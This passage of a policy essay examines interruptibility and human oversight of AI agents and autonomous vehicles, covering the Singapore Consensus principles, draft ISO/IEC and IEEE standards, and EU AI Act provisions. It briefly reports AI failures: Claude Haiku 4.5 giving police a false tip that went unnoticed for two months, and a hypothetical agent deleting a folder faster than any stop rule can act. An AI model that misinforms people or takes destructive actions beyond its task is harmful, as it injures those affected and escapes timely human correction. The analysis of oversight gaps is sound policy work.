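In the 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Interruptibility is the eighth. The list separates it from human oversight, which makes sense because a company can build a working stop mechanism and assign nobody to use it, or assign a supervisor who has no working way to stop the agent. The list also separates both from "runtime assurance" and "legibility".

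More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, including staff of leading AI developers, but it binds none of them. Bengio and colleagues caution that the evidence behind the principles varies, and that practices for systems of several agents are still being researched. They conclude that no single company can make agents safe, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. This agrees with Perez's objection to laws that assume there is a single place to stop a system.

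The second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, which defines intervenability, is unfinished. In June 2026, ISO/IEC listed it at stage 40.60, which means that national standards bodies had voted on the draft but the committee had not yet produced the final text. CEN gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date of the European version. Once published, the standard will provide terms for specifying and measuring quality, but it will not require any particular level. A buyer who wants an intervenable robot will still have to put that in the contract, with a time limit.

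IEEE's project P7009.1 is also in progress. The planned standard would define capabilities that help autonomous and semi-autonomous systems avoid unacceptable risk during operation. As part of an organisation's safety management, these capabilities would provide a basis for intervening when a system behaves anomalously. IEEE gave the work to the group that wrote its fail-safe standard, which could help connect fail-safe design with intervenability. But the published scope doesn't specify whether a person or another machine intervenes, and if the standard doesn't either, it could further blur the distinction between the two.

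### Which failures the rules would catch

The EU act is best suited to slow harms that people can already stop but would otherwise have no duty to stop. For example, Article 26(5) would oblige a bank to suspend a biased loan model once it had reason to suspect a risk to applicants' rights. This will help only if the bank compares its decisions across districts often enough to notice the bias.

The rules do much less about failures that nobody notices. Anthropic took two months to detect and report a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 had given the police, and a duty to suspend a system on suspicion applies only once someone is suspicious. Similarly, if a robot mistakes clear plastic for open floor, its stop button is useless unless someone is watching. Article 15(4)'s requirement of resilience to errors could cover this mistake, but it doesn't specify how many such errors a monitor may miss.

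Legal orders also have a hard time covering fast failures. If an agent deletes a folder in half a second, a deadline of 96 hours or 15 working days is too late to save the files. Only a safeguard already in the system, such as a recycle bin, can act in time. Article 15(4) permits such safeguards for high-risk systems but doesn't require any particular one, and an agent that tidies up project files probably isn't high-risk.

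A requirement to halt would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because the Cruise taxi halted and then moved again. Koopman's proposed condition for restarting would address this directly, but Perez's seven laws have no general rule on restarting.

The laws in Perez's survey would also have done little to help when traffic lights went dark in the same city. Their stop provisions don't specify how many operators a company needs or how quickly those operators must respond when hundreds of vehicles send requests for help at once. The city's proposal for joint emergency drills is more relevant to that failure than another stop button would be, because Waymo could already suspend its service and eventually did.
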